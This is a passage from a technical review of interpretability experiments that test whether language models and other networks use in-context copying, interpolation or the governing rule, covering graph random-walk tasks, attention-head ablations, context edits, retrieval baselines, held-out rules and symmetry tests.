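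### Words on a ring or a grid

Copying becomes possible again when the context contains the positions themselves. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) assigned unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" to the points of a graph. They then gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B sequences of these words, generated by a random walk on a square grid or by randomly choosing pairs of neighbours on a ring. They never gave the model the graph itself.

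Park and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each word over the last 50 tokens. They plotted the averages with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. As the context grew, the averages formed the shape of the ring or grid. When the words were days of the week in scrambled order, the usual weekly cycle still appeared in the first two directions, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

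To measure the fit without relying on pictures, they used the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy (the total probability it gave to valid next words) began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

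### Correct steps without a map

An induction head could make the same predictions without a map. Suppose the walk so far is "apple bird milk bird". Only "milk" has followed "bird", and copying it gives a valid next step because the walk only moves between neighbours. Once several different words have followed "bird", the model can divide the probability among them.

Park and colleagues considered this explanation and rejected it. They assumed that a copier is right whenever the current word has occurred before. With n equally likely words and a context of l words, the probability of this is

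p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

For 16 words, p is 0.64 after 16 words of context and 0.96 after 50. The model's accuracy didn't follow this curve on a ring of 50 words or a grid of 25, where it rose slowly and then faster. A version that required two earlier occurrences didn't fit either.

This comparison rules out only a perfect copier. Real induction heads may need many repetitions to outweigh the parts of the model that predict ordinary English. On the 4 × 4 grid, Llama took about 1,000 words to reach an accuracy of 0.90, long after copying had become possible. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* treats the comparison more cautiously. It repeats the task on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids, with new word assignments in each of 200 trials, and counts how often the current word in the actual walks already has one or two recorded successors. The resulting curves show when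 copying becomes possible, but they don't set an upper limit on what a model can learn about the graph.

In the ICLR Blogposts article *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) tested the copying explanation by switching off attention heads in the same Llama model. An induction circuit pairs previous-token heads with induction heads, which do the copying. The table gives approximate accuracies on the 4 × 4 grid with 1,400 words of context.

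| Heads switched off (of 1,024) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 |

When Arditi switched off the 32 induction heads, accuracy fell to 0.40 but the grid picture remained. Switching off the previous-token heads disrupted both the picture and the predictions.

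Arditi suggests that the picture is a by-product. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word, which is always a neighbour, so each word's average activation becomes a mixture of the word and its neighbours. On a ring, a simple version of this mixing is

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + ½(eᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ₊₁)

If the original vectors e are random and have many dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular. After one round of mixing, the cosine of the angle between two vectors is 0.67 for neighbouring words, 0.17 for words two places apart, and about 0 for words farther apart. The ring is now visible in the similarities, although no step computed its overall shape. Arditi applied the same operation to 16 random vectors on a grid, and PCA recovered the grid.

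Arditi acknowledges that the explanation doesn't account for why the grid appears only after many words, even though previous-token heads are active from the start. Park and colleagues also found that changing the activations along the main PCA directions affected the model's accuracy. This is some evidence that the model uses information in those directions, but that information may be about the preceding word rather than the shape of the graph.

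### An edge never walked

Testing a model on an edge that the walk has never crossed is the most direct way to tell whether it has learned a map or only recorded which word followed which. Suppose a walk has covered 15 of the 16 edges of a ring. A model that only copies earlier steps has no record of a step between the two words joined by the last edge, but a model that has inferred a ring could predict it.

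Such a query is hard to set up in a long context. If the steps of a random walk were independent, a 60-step walk on a 4 × 4 grid would leave about two of the 24 edges uncrossed, and a 200-step walk would almost always cross them all. The experimenter could forbid the walk from crossing an edge, but if a long walk never crosses an edge, that is good evidence that the edge doesn't exist. A model with an accurate map should then give it a low probability, just as a copier would.

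Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested unseen walks instead of unseen edges. They gave Gemma-2-27B random walks of up to 1,024 words on a 6 × 6 grid, followed by a five-word test walk. No four-word part of the test walk had appeared before. With a long context, the model gave valid neighbours clearly higher scores than other words. Including the test walk once earlier in the context made almost no difference (0.1 standard deviations). They take this as evidence that the model doesn't rely only on copying.

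But a mechanism that copies one word at a time would give the same result. The grid has 60 edges, or 120 counting both directions, so a walk of 1,024 words takes each single step about 8.5 times on average, and one more repetition adds little.

Their second experiment comes closer to the decisive query. The walk took place on a hidden 4 × 4 grid, and each place had four related words, such as four animals or four foods. At each step, the model saw one of the current place's words at random. Hosseini and colleagues then tested the model on word pairs they had withheld from the context. It separated neighbours from non-neighbours much better than in a short context (a difference of 2.2 standard deviations), though less well than with nothing withheld. Exact copying cannot predict a withheld pair, but a fuzzy induction head might, because other words from the same two places had followed each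 other. If "bread" had followed "horse", a head that treats "horse" and "cow" as similar could predict "bread" after "cow". The experiment is evidence that the model generalises across related words, but it does not test whether the model can infer an edge between places that is missing from the context.

### A ring against a grid

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contexts that alternated 100-token pieces of walks on a 16-word ring and a 4 × 4 grid, and varied the share of each. The model needed more context to become accurate on the grid than on the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler structures, since listing the grid's 24 edges takes 96 bits and listing the ring's 16 takes 64. They argue that induction heads would show no such preference.

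But copying could produce the same difference. In the long run, each directed step makes up 1/48 of a walk on the grid and 1/32 of a walk on the ring. A model that copies and must see each step a fixed number of times would therefore need 1.5 times as much context on the grid, which matches the ratio of 96 to 64.

When the two graphs shared their words and each supplied half of the context, PCA showed both shapes in perpendicular directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would produce one blended picture instead. Simulating Arditi's mixing operation on both graphs at once would test this, but they do not report doing so. Their numerical evidence is also less clear than the pictures, because the normalised energy for the ring rose from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, although a better fit should lower it.

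They also intervened on the model, using 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained one walk on each graph, both ending on the same word. Replacing the activations at the last word of one prompt with those from the other shifted the model's preference towards the other graph's neighbours, by 60% of the full difference at layer 16 and 99% at layer 30 of 32. The near-complete shift at layer 30 is unsurprising, because little computation remains after it.

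The intervention even raised the scores of neighbours whose edges were absent from the receiving prompt, but the prompt that supplied the activations may have contained those edges. If that prompt was a 1,400-token walk on the grid, it would have crossed each edge about 58 times on average. The transplanted activations could then contain successors that induction heads had already copied.

Steering provides evidence for a more general signal. Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged activations over 1,000 contexts from each graph, then added the grid average minus the ring average to activations in new ring contexts. This produced 45% of the full shift, compared with about 2% for a random vector of the same size. The steering had much less effect on edges absent from the context. They conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure work together. The results are compatible with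 that view but don't show how much each contributes to an ordinary prediction.

### Two steps at once

Another way to rule out direct copying is to ask about pairs of words that are never adjacent in the walk. After the walk, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave the model examples of a rule such as "two steps down", written only as pairs of words, and asked it to apply the rule to a new word (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*).

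Four open models, three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2, did poorly even though their activations reflected the graph. On the 4 × 4 grid, they were right about 40% of the time for rules of one and two steps. Guessing a recorded neighbour would give 33% for one step. Simple elimination does about as well for two steps. The grid has only eight pairs for the two-step rule, and the prompt showed six of them, which used 12 of the 16 words. Excluding the query word leaves three candidates, so a random choice is right a third of the time.

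The models could learn the rule itself, since some exceeded 75% accuracy on the same grid when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. Lepori and colleagues therefore call the learned map largely "inert", present but no help with the task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, 2025 models that write out their reasoning, did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

Worked examples can help a model use the map. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed up to 32 solved problems before the question. Each had its own walk and a new assignment of words to places, so the model couldn't copy the answer from them. Accuracy improved for all three Qwen3 models on all five graph shapes in the main experiment. Solved problems from differently shaped graphs helped too.

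A probe recovered the map equally well with and without the solved problems, so the improvement did not come from a better map. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the directions that encoded the map. This reduced the probability of the correct answer more than erasing random directions did, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained solved problems, which is causal evidence that the model uses the map, at least in part. But erasing random directions doesn't control for other useful information that the map's directions may contain. They also report that some of the improvement came from learning to eliminate candidates.

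## Tests that tell interpolation from use of the governing rule

Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe retrains a network on new tasks, and Kantamneni and colleagues' criteria test for particular quantities inside it. Experimenters can also change the input without altering the network, then check whether the forecast changes as it would if the network were copying, blending, fitting a curve or using the governing rule.

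### Editing the context

One test uses a point that moves round a circle of radius 1 in steps of 0.5 radians. A network receives the last 38 observations, about three turns, and forecasts the next position. The observation closest to that position is the one 25 steps before it, and the experimenter shifts this observation by 0.1. If the network copies the closest observation, its forecast also moves by 0.1. If it blends observations and gives this one a weight of 0.77, its forecast moves by 0.077. If it uses the local rule, 1.755xₜ − xₜ₋₁, its forecast doesn't move, because the rule uses only the two latest observations.

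This edit barely separates the local rule from a fitted curve. A least-squares fit of a sine and a cosine spreads its weight over all 38 observations, so shifting one moves the fit's forecast by only 0.005. Shifting the latest observation separates the two better, because the local rule multiplies that shift by 1.755.

The table adds three more edits, with figures calculated directly rather than measured in an experiment. The copier matches single positions, and the blender averages what followed the closest earlier positions on either side. The curve fitter assumes motion around a circle at the original speed. The local rule keeps its coefficients of 1.755 and −1 unless noted.

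| Edit | Copying | Blending | Curve fitting | Local rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit: error | 0.066 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift the observation 25 steps before the target by 0.1: movement of the forecast | 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Shift the latest observation by 0.1: movement of the forecast | 0, or a jump to another match | 0 if the weights stay the same | 0.005 | 0.18 |
| Keep only the last 10 observations: error | 0.49 | at least 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
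| Halve the speed two steps before the latest observation: error | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.18, or 0 if it measures the new speed |
| Shrink the radius by 1% per step: error relative to the radius | 0.27 | 0.24 | more than 0.2 | 0.01, or 0 if it measures the shrinking |

A model that copies its training data and a model that uses a local rule with the old speed stored in its parameters both make large errors after a change of speed, but the direction of the error helps to tell them apart. Copying produces a forecast that stays on the circle but runs ahead of the point, while the local rule produces a forecast inside the circle.

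Slow recovery after a change can even be the best available response. In one experiment in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, transformers received 30 input-output pairs, and the linear rule connecting inputs to outputs changed after the twelfth pair. A transformer given only the range of possible change points closely matched a Bayesian forecaster, which weighs every possible change point by how well it fits the data. Such a forecaster gives old observations some weight until the evidence for a change is strong. In another version, the new rule was roughly the reverse of the old one, and a transformer given the change point in advance used the old data to predict the new outputs.

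Shifted observations lie off the circle, and a network trained on perfect circles may respond to them unpredictably, so it helps to keep the shifts small and to try every observation in turn. A network that uses the governing rule can still respond slightly to old observations. For example, if it measures the speed from all 38 observations and then applies the local rule, pushing one old observation outwards by 0.1 moves the forecast by about 0.01.

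Deleting observations can make a network change its method. Chen and colleagues trained transformers on number sequences with some values hidden. Under the rule qₜ = qₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₂, a network without q₈ can calculate q₉ as 2q₇ + q₆. The networks' attention suggested that they switched to equivalent formulas like this when recent values were missing. A correct forecast after a deletion therefore shows that the network can forecast without the deleted observations, but it may still use them when they are available.

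Retraining with less information is even less conclusive. Vakalis trained world models that could infer a variable either from single frames or from changes over time. When only changes over time were available, a probe recovered the variable from the model's internal state with an R² of 0.90. When both sources were available, the models used single frames, even in settings where losing the changes over time would have increased the training loss more. Similarly, we may learn little about how a network forecasts from long contexts by retraining it on short ones.

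In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) edited the context of a network that predicts images of an agent on a 17 × 17 grid. A hidden rule determines what each command does, for example by rotating every command by 90 degrees or adding a wind that pushes the agent south. The context consists of up to 256 records, each with a command and the images before and after it. The network was trained on nine rules individually and tested on ten pairs of those rules that were absent from training.

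| Context | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| Right rule, same map | 69.1% |
| Right rule, different map | 69.1% |
| Wrong rule, same map | 22.0% |
| Commands moved to the next record | 40.2% |
| Resulting images moved to the next record | 29.2% |
| One record repeated 256 times | 36.8% |
| Records in reverse order | 69.1% |

The network evidently relies on which command led to which outcome. Records from another map worked just as well, so the network is unlikely to be copying stored images. It could still copy the agent's displacement from a record with the same command and add it to the current position. The result for reversed records follows from the design, since the network receives no information about their order.

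An experimenter can also edit what the network has stored about its context. In *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the researchers gave the forecaster TimesFM 2.5 several series with long histories, measured how the extra history changed its internal state, and averaged the changes. They then added this average to its state for a new series with a short history. This reduced the forecast error by 7.5%, and the effect was larger when the original series followed the same rule as the new one than when they followed the opposite rule. The added information came from other series, so the network wasn't copying the new series' past. But the result doesn't show whether the network received an estimate of the rule or just a typical pattern for that kind of series.

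### Comparing with retrieval

A retrieval baseline predicts only by looking up earlier observations, as parroting does for chaotic series. If it predicts as well as the network from the same context, accuracy alone is not evidence that the network does more than look up observations.

In Yan and colleagues' main test, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose from 31.6% without context to 69.3% with 256 records. The pairs were absent from training but appeared in the context, which showed the agent moving under the same rules as in the test. With five commands, each appears about 50 times in 256 records, so the model could often get the right answer by looking up an earlier move.

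Yan and colleagues ran a retrieval baseline in a separate test, where they withheld one setting of a rule from training, such as a particular angle of rotation. The baseline used the network's own image encoder to find the closest record. It then either copied the outcome or applied the same change to the present image, whichever worked better on validation data. The network beat it on all 13 withheld settings, including these four:

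| Withheld setting | Network, no context | Network, 256 records | Retrieval, 256 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 33.9% | 98.9% | 71.2% |
| North wind | 26.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| Moves of three cells | 48.9% | 67.3% | 51.8% |
| Gate on even rows | 66.8% | 87.3% | 72.3% |

The network beat retrieval on average but missed the gate, the feature that defines the rule. The gate blocks sideways moves in every second row. On the 507 test questions where the gate should have stopped the agent, the network's accuracy fell from 52.6% without context to 0.4% with 256 records. These questions make up about 12% of the test and account for nearly all of the network's errors. The network seems to have predicted movement as if there were no gate. If blocked moves were as common in the context as in the test, about 30 of the 256 records contradicted that prediction.

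Beating this baseline also doesn't rule out better forms of interpolation. The baseline uses a single record, and a program that averaged many records or fitted a local rule to them might do better, as local linear regression did on chaotic systems. A network that loses to retrieval isn't necessarily copying, since it may have a poor estimate of the rule or need more training. With the smallest training budget in Yan and colleagues' main environment, accuracy on the unseen pairs was 30.5% with or without 256 records.

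### Holding out what similarity cannot reach

Interpolation gives the wrong result when the correct answer for a new case is the opposite of the answers for the most similar known cases. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, used this to build a test from a row of 101 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Gray left the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns out of the training signal wherever that pattern occurred.

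Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, which should give 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell (110, 101 and 011) all give 0. The three that differ in two cells give 1, and 000 gives 0. If each pattern's vote has a weight w(d) that depends on the number of differing cells d, the votes for 1 minus the votes for 0 are

3w(2) − 3w(1) − w(3)

This can't be positive if closer patterns count at least as much as more distant ones. Gray proves similar results for several other similarity-based methods.

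A two-layer transformer could nevertheless recover the hidden outcome. It had to predict four steps in a row from its own predictions, so a wrong value for the hidden pattern caused errors at later steps, in cells where the training signal included the correct value. With short training, only 8 of 80 runs succeeded. With longer training on the six patterns that had failed, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. On a related rule, no network trained to predict just one step succeeded.

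Success in this test rules out interpolation between the patterns as the network receives them, but not between internal representations. A standard similarity method could sometimes recover the hidden outcome from the activations after the transformer's last layer, though the network first had to compute a representation in which similarity was useful.

Gray's second task has no such proof, but it uses ordinary next-token training. The network receives five numbers, a, b, c, d and u, and has to find two operations such that applying the first to a and b, then the second to the result and c, gives d. For example, if a = 5, b = 3, c = 18 and d = 22, the operations are XOR and OR on the numbers' binary digits, because 5 XOR 3 = 6 and 6 OR 18 = 22. The network names the operations and writes the first result, then applies the second operation to that result and u. There are seven operations,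 which make 49 ordered pairs, and Gray withheld each pair in turn and trained on the other 48.

The transformer averaged 41.8% accuracy on the withheld pairs, compared with 4.3% for kernel ridge regression, the best interpolation baseline. The transformer's accuracy on individual pairs ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. Nearest-neighbour search scored zero, as expected, since no training example contained the withheld pair.

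A tougher comparison is a program that infers a table for each operation from the training examples and then tries every pair of operations. It scored above 99% on all seven pairs for which Gray lists its results. The transformer did more than interpolate between inputs, but it combined the operations much less reliably than this program.

Gray also edited the inputs for XOR followed by OR, one of the withheld pairs. Replacing c and d with values that fit a different second operation led the network to output the new operation in 77% to 100% of cases. Replacing a and b left its output for the second operation unchanged in 94% to 100% of cases. This is good evidence that the network connects each operation with the right inputs, at least for this pair.

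Failure on a withheld case is harder to interpret than success. The training data may not determine the answer, or the network may need a longer run to find it, as in the short runs on the row of cells.

### Testing outside the training range

Detecting interpolation between training examples requires a different kind of test. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested for it in video generators they had trained on simulated moving shapes. In the tests with one or two balls, each generator received the first three frames of a video, enough to measure a ball's speed, and had to generate the rest.

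For balls at constant speed, a generator with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average velocity error of 0.012 within the training range and 0.427 outside it. Increasing the number of training videos from 30,000 to 3 million did not consistently reduce the error outside the range. When Kang and colleagues removed the middle speeds from training, balls at those speeds tended to drift towards the faster or slower speeds in the training data. When the gap was narrower, the generator usually interpolated correctly.

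Kang and colleagues also trained generators on fast balls and tested them on slower ones. A generator trained only on balls moving right made the slow balls move too fast. When the training data also included mirrored videos, some slow balls reversed direction after the given frames. They suggest that the generator had matched these balls to mirrored training videos. A slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to one moving left, so the match makes more sense if the generator compares images. A slow ball hardly moves in three frames, which makes its direction hard to see. Mirroring made the data symmetric, but it also added more videos that the generator could wrongly imitate.

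The generators did better on new combinations of familiar objects than they did outside the training range. In these videos, several objects started at rest and then interacted, and the generators received only the first frame. As the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of physically implausible results on unseen combinations fell from 67% to 10%. The generators could therefore handle some kinds of new scenes, even though they failed outside the training range.

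Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, used the same simulator to test a different design, Latent Dynamics Reasoning. Their network turns each frame into a small set of coordinates. Fixed arithmetic then calculates velocity and acceleration from three frames, and the network learns only how the acceleration changes:

xₜ₊₁ = 3xₜ − 3xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂ + f

A single model trained on five kinds of motion had an average position error of 0.050 within the training range and 0.068 outside it. A video generator like Kang and colleagues' had errors of 0.086 and 0.592, so its error increased about 28 times as much.

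Much of this success comes from the design. For a ball at constant speed or in free fall, the formula is exact with f = 0, so the network only has to learn accurate coordinates. Bounces and collisions depend more on f, and their error grew more outside the training range, by 0.044 for bouncing balls compared with 0.002 for balls at constant speed. On the circle with steps of 0.5 radians, the formula with f = 0 would be off by 0.12. The results come from single training runs, but they show that a network can generalise far beyond its training range if its designers supply most of the rule.

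Context can also help outside the training range. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, the network controlled a simulated mass that responded more strongly to commands than in any training example. With 256 records in its context, the network's accuracy at picking the correct next image from 64 candidates rose from 11.7% to 32.9%. This doesn't show that the network used the governing rule, because copying from the context works on a circle of any size and at any steady speed. A network that copies can therefore pass a test outside the training range that a network with an approximate version of the rule might fail.

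### Rotating and relabelling the context

If the governing rule has rotation symmetry, rotating the whole context should rotate the forecast by the same angle. This property is called equivariance. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from invariance, where the correct answer stays the same when the context changes. In a sorting task, for example, renaming the classes should rename the answer, but reordering the examples should not change it.

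A copier passes the rotation test. Let Q be the rotation and xₛ the earlier position closest to the current position xₜ. Rotation preserves distances, so the copier finds the same match and outputs Qxₛ₊₁, its old forecast rotated. Fitting a circle also passes, as does blending if its weights depend only on distances. DynaBase, the formula for chaotic systems that includes copying as a special case, has this symmetry by design. An induction head likewise passes the relabelling test for words on a ring, because swapping "apple" and "sand" throughout the context also swaps them in its prediction.

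If a network fails the test, its forecast depends on absolute positions or on particular labels. The network may be rounding coordinates to bins or memorising paths in particular places, but a network that has learned the governing rule accurately in only some directions would also fail.

Networks can learn symmetry well before they master the main task. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and Maser (2025) studied networks trained on molecular data without built-in rotation symmetry in their design. Within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, imperfect symmetry accounted for at most 2% of the error on new data. Shen and colleagues' explanation is that the symmetry is easier to learn than the predictions.

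Designers can also guarantee that a model passes a symmetry test by building the symmetry into it. The world models in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) have built-in rotation symmetry, so they generalise to orientations absent from training. On data like those in training, they were no more accurate than models without it. Success at new orientations therefore shows that the symmetry works, but is little evidence of how the model predicts motion.

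Lutz and colleagues give an example of a symmetric network that works by blending. They trained small transformers to classify points from labelled examples, and forced every layer to treat all coordinates and class names alike. This constraint left the predictions almost unchanged and made the weights simple enough to read as a formula. At each layer, the network compares the examples by position and label, then moves each one's position and label towards a weighted average of the others. It uses the examples to update the point it has to classify in the same way. The transformers had only attention layers, which favours averaging, so the result may not carry over to full transformers.

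A symmetry test is more informative if the experimenter transforms only part of the context. On the circle, they can mirror all but the last few observations, so that the older part of the path runs clockwise and the recent part anticlockwise. A copier that matches single positions then repeats a step in the wrong direction and misses by roughly one radius, while the local rule still predicts the next position exactly. Rotating the older observations would be less useful, because they would still run in the right direction and the copier could find another good match.
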